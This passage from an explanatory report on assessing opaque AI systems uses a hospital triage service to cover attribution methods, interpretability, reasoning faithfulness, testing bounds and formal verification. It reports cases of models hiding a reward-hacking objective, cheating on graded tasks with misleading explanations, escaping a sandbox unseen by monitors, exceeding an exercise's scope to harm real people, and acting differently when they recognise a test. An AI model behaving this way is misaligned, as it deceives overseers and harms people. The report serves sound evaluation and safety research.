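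Changing the model can also change the explanation, even when the predictions stay the same. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared pairs of models with identical predictions, making 93,510 comparisons across 24 data sets. In 35.4% of them, the two models' Shapley values ranked the features substantially differently, with a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type had similar rankings, and most of the large differences were between types, such as decision trees and linear models. A linear model gives each feature a fixed weight, so its explanation cannot show that a feature, such as a symptom, matters only in combination with another.

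Thackshanaramana calls this an "explanation lottery", which is apt for the person who receives the explanation. It is less alarming for an assessor, because two models can reach the same outputs by different routes, as the models that read A and B do, and good explanations of them should differ. An explanation therefore applies only to the version of the model it was produced for.

Retraining makes this a problem even within one type of model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete. The proof, which a computer has checked, assumes that training can produce one good model that relies more on feature A and another that relies more on feature B. A faithful ranking would put A first for one model and B first for the other, but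 a stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete ranking has to put either A or B first. In the paper's survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had unstable rankings.

They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where features are interchangeable. The result is stable, but it describes a family of models, and the hospital is buying only one of them. An assessor who wants to know what the version on sale relies on has to give up stability under retraining. Caraker and colleagues also call audits for indirect discrimination based on these attributions unreliable. That is a fair objection when a provider submits explanations of its March model as evidence about the model it retrained in June, but it does not show that those explanations were wrong about the March model.

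### What an attribution implies about behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that attributions from a large class of methods can fail completely as a guide to how a model will behave, which is what a certifier wants to know. Even if "interpreter" has a share of zero, removing the word from the note could change the model's output.

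Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to features add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a baseline, a set of comparison cases. It is linear if, for a model that adds up the separate effects of its features, it gives each feature the share it would have on its own. The commonly used Shapley methods have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from a baseline case to the actual one.

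The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature must vary over a continuous range around the patient's value, with some of the baseline outside the small neighbourhood of interest. The researchers expect the same result for discrete features with more than a few values. Second, the class of possible models must include one that behaves in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and follows a few straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models.

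Now let a user try to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the patient, such as "the priority rises with this blood value" and "it falls", from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the chance of answering "falls" when that is true, and specificity the chance of answering "rises" when that is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem gives

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

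A user who ignored the model and answered "falls" at random 30% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing. This is because the shares must add up to a total, which makes each share depend on the model's behaviour far from the patient. One can change that distant behaviour to give a share any value without changing the behaviour near the patient.

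The guarantee fails for the worst-case model, but explanations of a real triage model might be much more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested explanation methods on networks they had trained on eight standard data sets. They checked whether each method could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data but were also near chance on images. There was no way to know in advance which method would work.

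Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Suppose the output can never change more than $L$ times as fast as the feature. To detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, $n$ random queries succeed with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, an effect of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, five queries find the effect 92% of the time. The number grows very quickly when several features vary together, to roughly 20,000 queries for ten features. An assessor will seldom know $L$ for a large network either, so this is more a demonstration that direct testing can work than a ready-made procedure. But a suspicion about one word in a note is cheap to check.

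### An explanation from an interested party

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) adds the problem of conflicting interests to the earlier difficulties, which would arise even if everyone wanted the truth. When developers debug their own model, the people who produce the explanation and the people who use it want the same thing. But a bank that has to explain why it refused a loan has a reason to avoid a revealing explanation, because the applicant might use it to challenge the decision.

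Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decision usually has no unique true reason against which anyone could check the provider's explanation. A provider can therefore shape its model's explanations without an outsider being able to show that it did anything wrong. Explanations may also look reassuring when there is nothing to explain. On one breast cancer dataset, the researchers found it hard to distinguish the Shapley explanations of a classifier that was 96% accurate from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

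The researchers then consider an examiner who wants to check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model. To do this, the examiner has to be able to run the model, and could then test it directly for discrimination, using cases the provider did not choose. The researchers conclude that once the examiner has that access, "the explanations are useless". An examiner who could see the source code and training data could run more powerful tests, but still could not tell which of several consistent explanations is correct.

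Certification is partly adversarial in this sense. The triage provider wants the service to be good, but it also wants the certificate, and it knows more about the model than anyone who will read the file. This makes the certification experts' warning that evidence can have the right form and still be wrong more important.

The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) reached a similar conclusion in January 2025. BSI's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) accepts that explanation methods help researchers make discoveries and companies improve their models. However, it finds secure and reliable use of post-hoc explanations "questionable" in assessment procedures and digital consumer protection. BSI wrote it partly for experts on the committees turning the EU's AI Act into practical requirements, so that they would know about the problems before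 writing explanation tools into a standard.

### If the assessor runs the tools

The best reply to these criticisms is that explanation tools find real errors. Some of the certification experts had seen them do so, and Bordt and colleagues themselves recommend the tools for debugging. An assessor who chooses the tools and the notes, and runs the analysis, has no reason to prefer a flattering explanation.

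Suppose an explanation tool marks "interpreter" as one of the words that most often lowers a patient's priority. The assessor can take 500 notes, add or remove the word without changing the medical facts, and count how many patients' priorities change. If many do, the hospital has important evidence that the word affects priority. That evidence comes from the 500 pairs of notes, so it doesn't depend on whether the tool used the best version of the Shapley value or whether another tool would have ranked the word ninth.

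Explanations are useful even to people who can run the model, because they can suggest what to test. A direct test is better evidence, but someone has to think of it first. A nurse's note contains thousands of words and phrasings to vary, and a tool that narrows them down to twenty saves the assessor a lot of work, even if fifteen turn out to be harmless.

A report that flags nothing is much weaker evidence. If no tool marks "interpreter", the assessor should not conclude that the word has no effect, because Bilodeau and colleagues show that this inference is unsafe. An explanation can therefore help to fail a system much more easily than it can help to pass one.

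Even a correct finding about which features a model uses needs interpretation. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) gives an example with two features, only one of which contains any information about the answer. If the noise in the two is related, a model can use the uninformative feature to cancel noise in the informative one, which makes it more accurate. In triage, the name of the nurse on duty might be such a feature. It doesn't indicate how ill a patient is, but one nurse may write "severe" where another writes "moderate", and a good model could correct for this. An assessor who required models to use only symptoms would fail the more accurate model.

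Running explanation tools requires access to the model. Gradient methods need its parameters, and Shapley tools need to run it many times on each note. Explanations can also reveal something about the training data, so a provider with patients' records has a legitimate reason to limit them.

### The model's internal computation

Attribution methods relate a model's inputs to its outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the steps of computation that the network has learned to perform in between. They study its activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it processes a text. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks these down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then label each feature by the texts that activate it, for instance "mentions of pregnancy".

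If this worked well enough, it would restore some of what assessors lost when learned rules replaced written ones. A 2025 exercise gave grounds for optimism. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in the systems that scored it during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed.

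The result strongly supports giving assessors more than black-box access. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data and question the model. *AuditBench* (2026) makes it easier to separate these contributions. An AI agent investigates models with planted behaviours, 16 times for each combination of model and tool set. Some tools only prompt the model, while others read or alter its activations. A laboratory could also use planted faults to test its own auditors before letting them sign off on assessments.

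A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, though. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied surprising behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator pick out odd responses and try to explain them by editing the prompt. One model, Gemma-3-27B, misread a short piece of code containing a function with two inputs called "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's result in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had misled the model.

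This gave the researchers a large set of edits with known effects. They showed a second AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also use one of three tools that read activations: a sparse autoencoder, and two that describe activations in ordinary language. None of the tools improved the predictions, although earlier work had used all three successfully on models with planted behaviours. The result was the same for both models under study and for predictors from three companies, and it did not change after a stronger AI model spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings for each tool.

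The tools affected the agents' answers, but they misled about as much as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but almost never linked the two. One tool's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. An assessor would have the same difficulty with a tool that finds "short note" and "low priority" active at the same time but doesn't show whether one caused the other.

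The models were fairly small, and the researchers excluded tools that alter activations because using them comes close to running the experiment. The test also supplied the edit to judge, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden objective does not know what to try. Activation tools might still be useful for working that out. For the ordinary faults of a triage model, the study's results support editing the notes. A complete investigation of one odd behaviour cost about one or two dollars.

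Developers already use evidence from inside a model when assessing it before release. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 included experiments that suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. Such an experiment can expose a weakness in test results that no amount of further prompting would reveal. But Anthropic carried out this assessment itself, and an independent body could repeat it only with access to the model's parameters.

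Designing the model differently may avoid some of these problems. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that post-hoc methods can succeed but cannot guarantee a faithful explanation, because ordinary training rewards only prediction and does not tie predictions to concepts that people can read. The paper instead pursues training language models with that tie built in. This would extend Rudin's case for interpretable models from tables to free text, where the triage service needs an interpretable model. An assessor would still have to ask whether such a model would miss more urgent cases, and how many.

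### The model's written reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. For a doctor, reasoning such as "Chest pain, age 60, short of breath, so see first" is the most natural kind of explanation, and getting it takes no extra work or access to the model's parameters. The reasoning is evidence about the model only if it is faithful, meaning that the reasons in the text are the ones that determined the answer.

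To measure whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, researchers usually add a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question and compare the model's answers with and without this hint. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. In a 2025 test by Anthropic's researchers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now far out of date, and developers have since trained models specifically to be more open about such influences.

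Better scores on this test may not carry over to other settings. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hase and Potts in which one method raised scores by 35 percentage points with planted hints but by only two on more general questions. In their own work with reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even after reading the visible reasoning. So if the triage model had learned to treat short notes as a sign of a mild complaint, its reasoning might cite the patient's steady pulse every time instead of the note's length.

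Models can be trained to report more accurately on what affects their behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed their behaviour, using the measured effects of real edits as the correct answers. The models improved substantially, including on prompts from a new source and on planted hints, neither of which had been part of the training. Training them to give open-ended explanations, which are closer to what a doctor would read, had mixed results. An assessor could use the same kind of question to check a provider's claim that its model's reasoning is reliable. For example, the assessor could ask the model whether the patient's sex affected the ranking, then change the sex and check whether the ranking changes.

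Written reasoning can still reveal a fault. If the text for one patient reads "frequent visitor, probably exaggerating", that is reason enough to investigate how the service treats frequent visitors, even if nobody has shown that the sentence determined the ranking. Reasoning that never mentions a patient's ethnic background is much weaker evidence that ethnicity had no effect on the ranking.

### From a mechanism to a bound

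All the explanations above are hypotheses about what a model does, which somebody has to test case by case. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried to derive a guarantee from an explanation. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers. They then worked out how the networks did it and used this understanding to prove a lower bound on the networks' accuracy over all possible inputs.

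For a task this small, running the network on every input also gives a guarantee. This requires no understanding of the network, but the work multiplies with each number added to the input. Knowing the mechanism allows a shorter proof, because one argument can cover many inputs at once. The researchers compared 102 ways of constructing these proofs, on networks from 151 separate training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of it gave a tighter bound.

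This provides a test of understanding that does not depend on whether an explanation looks plausible. If the account of the mechanism is wrong or incomplete, the proof remains valid, but the accuracy it guarantees drops, perhaps too low to be useful. The main obstacle was the part of the computation that the explanation left out. The proof has to allow for the worst case in each small unexplained part, and these allowances add up across the network's steps. The triage model has far more steps than a network that picks the largest number, and nobody can yet define mathematically what makes its ranking correct.

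## How much can testing show when nobody can explain the system?

Nobody can yet derive a useful guarantee from the inner workings of a model as large as the one behind the triage service. But an assessor can run the model on many notes and count its mistakes without knowing how it works. Under certain conditions, that count supports a precise statement about how often the model fails.

### The bound from a clean test

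Let $p$ be the share of urgent patients whom the service ranks too low. If the assessor draws $n$ urgent cases at random, the chance that the service gets all of them right is $(1-p)^n$. The assessor then looks for the failure rate at which a clean test would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

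If the failure rate were above about $3/n$, more than 95% of tests with $n$ cases would produce at least one miss. An assessor who finds no misses can therefore state with one-sided 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. The 95% means that the method sets the limit too low in at most one test in 20, not that this particular service has a 95% chance of being under the limit.

If the service ranks 3,000 urgent patients correctly, the limit on its miss rate is 0.1%. A hospital that sees 20 urgent patients a day would need five months to collect that many notes. This limit applies to urgent patients as a whole. If 2% of them need an interpreter, the test includes only 60 such patients, and the limit for this group is about 5%. A service that misses one in 25 of these patients would still have a 9% chance of ranking all 60 correctly.

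To lower the limit for these patients to 0.1%, the assessor would need 3,000 of them, which would take a random sample of 150,000 urgent patients. Searching specifically for notes from patients who needed an interpreter is much quicker, but the assessor can do this only for groups that someone has thought to check.

Good systems also often fail a zero-failure test. A service with a miss rate of 0.05%, half the allowed 0.1%, would get through 3,000 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. The assessor can instead plan a larger test that allows one miss. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is then about $4.7/n$, so roughly 4,750 cases are enough for 0.1%. The assessor has to choose the plan beforehand, because adding cases after each miss until the result is good enough invalidates the 95% confidence. If the provider retrains the model to fix a miss, the assessor has to start the count again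 from zero.

### Why testing cannot reach very low failure rates

Showing that the system fails in at most one in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without a failure, which is as many urgent patients as this hospital sees in four years. The provider will probably have replaced the model by then.

Software that flies aircraft would need far longer tests. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than $10^{-9}$. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours. The first failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. American roads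 had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so showing that self-driving cars are at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years. Developers can collect the miles faster by putting more cars on public roads, but other road users then share the risk.

Engineers have tried to shorten testing by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli checked this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as its developers removed six bugs. Even if that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The method works even less well for a learned model, because retraining to fix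 one fault can introduce others.

The triage service is easier to test than an aircraft in one way, because a copy of its model could read a year's notes in an afternoon. Butler and Finelli point out that tests can show very low failure rates for a system that receives few inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing shrinks to 16 months. But they also warn that somebody still has to decide whether each answer was right. If three doctors spend five minutes each on a case, 30,000 cases take 7,500 hours of their time.

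Using two triage models and acting on the more cautious ranking does not avoid the limits of testing. If each model misses 1% of urgent patients and they fail independently, both will miss only one urgent patient in 10,000. But Butler and Finelli reject this argument for separately written programs, because verifying independence at such low failure rates would require the tests it was supposed to replace. Two models trained on similar notes would probably make some of the same mistakes, such as treating short notes as mild complaints.

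Testing can still support modest claims. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but accepts that this is unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and Ashmore worries that developers who only follow the standard will miss chances to reduce risk. A hospital has reason to share that worry if it receives only a list of completed procedures when the developer could have provided a measured miss rate of, say, 0.1%.

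### What earlier evidence can add

An assessor rarely starts from complete ignorance. Bayesian statistics gives a way to combine earlier evidence with a new test. An assessor who initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, and then sees $n$ clean cases, should put the chance that the next $m$ cases are also clean at

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 3,000 cases without a miss, the chance that the next 3,000 will also have none is therefore only about one half. This is much less reassuring than the 0.1% limit, although both come from the same test.

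Earlier evidence counts in this calculation as extra test cases. If the same version of the service has already handled 27,000 urgent patients elsewhere without a miss, 3,000 new cases without a miss bring the total to 30,000 and lower the limit to one in 10,000. The older cases count in full only if the version is the same, the other hospitals' notes resemble this hospital's, and someone there would have noticed a miss. If the assessor instead assumes that the provider's engineering is worth 27,000 cases, nine tenths of the evidence for the claim is that assumption. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification.

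People can prove only a few properties of an opaque model for all inputs. For its other properties, the most useful earlier evidence is the results of past tests, which have the same weaknesses as the new results.

### Whether the test resembles real use

The bound applies only to the population from which the assessor drew the cases. If the notes come from March and April, they will include hardly any patients with heatstroke, so the 0.1% limit can't be relied on in July. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, points out in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that how people will use AI systems in different settings is hard to predict. A hospital at least knows who its patients were last year, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant may have no population to draw cases from.

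Even tests that carefully imitate real use can give different results from real use itself. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared tests of agents on long tasks with comparable decisions from real use. The agents had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models responded correctly less often in the tests than in real use. The tests therefore made the systems look worse than they were, which is safer than making them look better, but an assessor has no reason to expect the next test to err in the same direction.

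The cases must also be independent, and repeated runs of one case are not. In the joint exercise by the Singaporean and Korean institutes, each institute ran twelve scenarios ten times per model. If a model passed all 120 runs, the formula would give a limit of 2.5%. But if the result depends mostly on the scenario, the test has only twelve independent cases and the limit is about 22%. The hospital would have the same problem if it tested ten rewrites of one patient's note, or hundreds of notes by a single nurse.

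Repeating a test is still useful because a model may respond differently each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. A tester who ran the exercise only once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Testers also need new cases to learn how a model copes with different patients, because repeated runs of one case only show how much its responses to that case vary.

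### Scoring errors and leaked questions

A failure that nobody notices counts as a success. If the assessor's scoring catches a share $s$ of the misses, a clean test limits only the misses it can catch, and the limit on the true rate becomes

$$p < \frac{3}{s\,n}$$

With 3,000 cases and scoring that catches half the misses, the limit on the miss rate is 0.2%. An assessor who doesn't know the share of misses caught, $s$, cannot set a limit. In triage, $s$ depends on the judgment of doctors, who disagree. In the study of reworded clinical cases by Gourabathina and colleagues, the doctors matched the majority view only 90.5% of the time. With that much disagreement, an assessor cannot establish a miss rate of one in 1,000 without restricting the test to clear cases or using later outcomes, such as admission to intensive care.

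Scoring becomes harder when the system can influence the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute built an automated monitor to detect models that cheat on its tests, and checked it against known examples to estimate how many cases it misses. The institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. In one case, staff accidentally set up a hacking test that no model could solve. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. A score of zero would have suggested that the model lacked skill, and would not have shown this behavior.

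Newer models are also better at avoiding such monitors. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from 2 December, presents results from pre-release tests. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes an experiment in which models tried to escape a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach and do. The monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, but an assessor who counted alarms would still have recorded far too few failures.

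Human scorers can make the same mistake. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes testing whether Claude Fable 5.2 would cheat on programming tasks. The automatic grader marked some solutions as cheating, but the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice first suspected a fault in the grader. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's explanations differed from those in its code. A doctor who reads a triage model's reasons before judging its ranking risks the same error, so the assessor should collect the doctors' judgements before showing them the reasons.

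The arithmetic also fails if the model has already seen the test cases. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text, which can include public test questions and their answers. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Several models did noticeably worse on the new problems, although the leading models' scores barely changed. Those models and problems are now old, but comparing scores on public and newly written questions is still a sound way to check for this problem.

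A model can also adapt to a test it encounters while working. In one of peralice's checks, Fable 5.2 had to speed up a program, and it tailored part of its solution to the data used for scoring. It scored well, but the score showed little about how the solution would perform on other data.

The triage service's provider may have trained the model on notes about patients in the assessor's sample. The model might then reproduce the outcome for a patient it has seen but fail on a similar patient it has not. If 40% of the 3,000 cases were in the training data, only the other 1,800 count, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.17%. The assessor can avoid this problem by using notes that nurses wrote after training ended. Checking whether the model reveals data about the patients in its training notes requires different tests.

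### A randomised trial

A randomised trial avoids several of these difficulties. Researchers randomly assign people to a service with or without AI and compare their outcomes. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, including in ways nobody has measured, so the researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the AI without explaining how it works.

The largest recent example comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, which compared AI support with the standard practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This is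 a good outcome for judging an opaque system because it depends on who later turned out to have cancer rather than on whether experts agreed with the AI.

The trial included 105,934 women aged 40 to 74. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial AI system gave each mammogram in the AI group a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also highlighted suspicious areas, according to The ASCO Post, and its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 mammograms.

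The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (HealthDay, 2026). Screening with AI support found a larger share of the cancers than the 73.8% found in the control group. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

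The 12% reduction in AusDoc's title could be due to chance. The two rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women, and the difference of 11 is smaller than the typical chance variation of about 13. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, and it did. That result is enough to make the AI attractive to a screening programme short of radiologists, and it is stronger evidence than any explanation of how the system reads a mammogram.

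A certificate based on the trial would still need a narrow scope. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial does not support using the AI alone. All the women were in Sweden's screening programme, and the researchers tested only one commercial system. They had to follow the women for two years to count interval cancers, and a supplier could release several new versions in that time. Even with about 53,000 women in each group, they could not reliably distinguish 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women from 1.76, so they would not have detected a fault that affects one woman in 50,000.

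A triage trial would be quicker because most of the harm from a bad ranking appears within days. The hospital could use the service on randomly chosen days and the nurses' own ranking on the others, then compare how long urgent patients waited and how many deteriorated. It should randomise days rather than patients, since moving one patient up the list changes the wait for everyone else.

### Models that recognise a test

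Unlike an AI system that reads mammograms, a modern language model may be able to detect that it is being tested, and it can behave differently as a result. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes similar findings by Neo Research for the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

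A model's ability to recognise a test matters if it changes how the model behaves. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines evidence on this that Anthropic published when it released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. The judge gave 43% of the transcripts a score of 6 or higher, meaning that the investigator could connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%.

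That 43% is hard to interpret. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate whether awareness of being tested made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Karvonen and colleagues also found that tools that read activations are a weak basis for claims about causes. The share of choices that depended on recognising the test could therefore be well below 43%, or above it if the tools missed some.

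Changing the prompt gives more direct evidence. In one programming environment that tempted models to cheat, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, so the result is relevant to Mythos as well. The result comes from a few days' work, and peralice chose the line that seemed most likely to have an effect.

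Hsu and Arnesen's results seem to conflict with this. Telling agents only that they were being evaluated did not significantly change their performance. A correct description of the evaluation's purpose shifted performance substantially in one direction, and an incorrect description shifted it in the other. The two findings are compatible if agents respond mainly to information about a test's purpose. The line that peralice added mentioned agent behaviour, which comes close to naming the purpose. The models also differed, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. If it is right, a test may be most misleading when the model can tell exactly which behaviour the assessor is looking for.

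An assessor cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to find out whether it noticed the test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 does not always say when it is aware of being evaluated. Models can also do much more than before without writing anything down. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The previous best was about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than expected.

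### What recognition does to a behavioural certificate

The $3/n$ bound holds only if the model fails as often in use as in the test. If a model behaves more carefully whenever it suspects a test, only the cases in which it suspected nothing show how it behaves unguarded. If it suspected a test in 96% of 3,000 cases without a failure, 120 cases remain, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. Even 2.5% is optimistic, because the model may have suspected a test in some of the 120 cases without saying so. More tests of the same kind would help little, since the model would recognise most of those as well.

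AISI's 96% figure comes from tests of conduct, which often involve a contrived temptation. A nurse's note with a request to rank the patient looks like ordinary work. A model that misreads "head splitting since breakfast" will probably misread it in a test too, because nothing in the task shows what the assessor wants to see. A model's recognizing that it is being tested therefore undermines a measured miss rate much less than it undermines a claim that an agent never oversteps its permissions.

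The assessor can still reveal the test by accident. Hospitals often replace names with placeholders to protect patients before sharing notes, and a model could take the placeholders as a sign that no real patient is waiting. Realistic invented names would avoid this. The assessor can also run some of the notes twice, with and without a line saying they are part of a test of fair treatment, and report how much the rankings change. A large change means the clean results do not support a claim about ordinary use, while a small change is mildly reassuring.

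Bad behaviour in a test is important evidence even if the model believed nothing was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during AISI's exercise. In simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as evidence of a failure even when the model describes the situation as a simulation. A provider should therefore not be able to dismiss a failed test because the model knew it was being tested, although that knowledge does make a pass weaker evidence.

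The hospital can remove most clues that the model is being tested by running the service silently for five months on real notes as they arrive, while nurses rank the patients as usual and never see its output. The model then receives exactly what it would receive in use. This works because the service only makes recommendations. An agent that books beds or sends messages cannot be tested this way, because its later steps depend on the results of its earlier ones. Its assessor has to build a simulated hospital, and the model may detect that it is not real.

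## What can be proved about an unexplained model or enforced around it?

A test covers only the cases that somebody runs, whereas a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. A proof requires the model's parameters and the arithmetic it performs, but not an explanation of the model. When a model is too large for a proof, the provider can put simple limits around it, and the assessor can examine those instead.

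### Covering every input in a region

Neural networks consist of many small units called neurons. Take one that computes $y=\max(0,\,2a-b)$ from two measurements, $a$ and $b$, and suppose that the triage service treats a patient as urgent whenever $y$ is above 0.4. The instruments are imprecise, so the nurse knows only that $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible value of $2a-b$ combines the smallest $a$ with the largest $b$, and the highest combines the largest $a$ with the smallest $b$:

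$$0.8-0.3=0.5\;\le\;2a-b\;\le\;1.2-0.1=1.1$$

These values are all positive, so taking the maximum with 0 changes nothing, and $y$ lies between 0.5 and 1.1. This is always above the threshold of 0.4, so the patient counts as urgent for every combination of values in the two ranges, whereas a million tests would have shown this only for the million combinations tested.

Verification programs use a method called bound propagation to carry such ranges through a whole network, layer by layer. The method works without anyone knowing what any neuron represents, whereas Jason Gross and colleagues had to understand a mechanism to derive their bounds. Bound propagation produces an ordinary mathematical proof, which doesn't hide the model from the assessor as a cryptographic proof can.

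Researchers most often try to prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular input never change the answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, define it for an input $x$ with the correct answer $y$ as

$$\forall x'\in B_p(x,\varepsilon):\quad \arg\max_i f_i(x')=y$$

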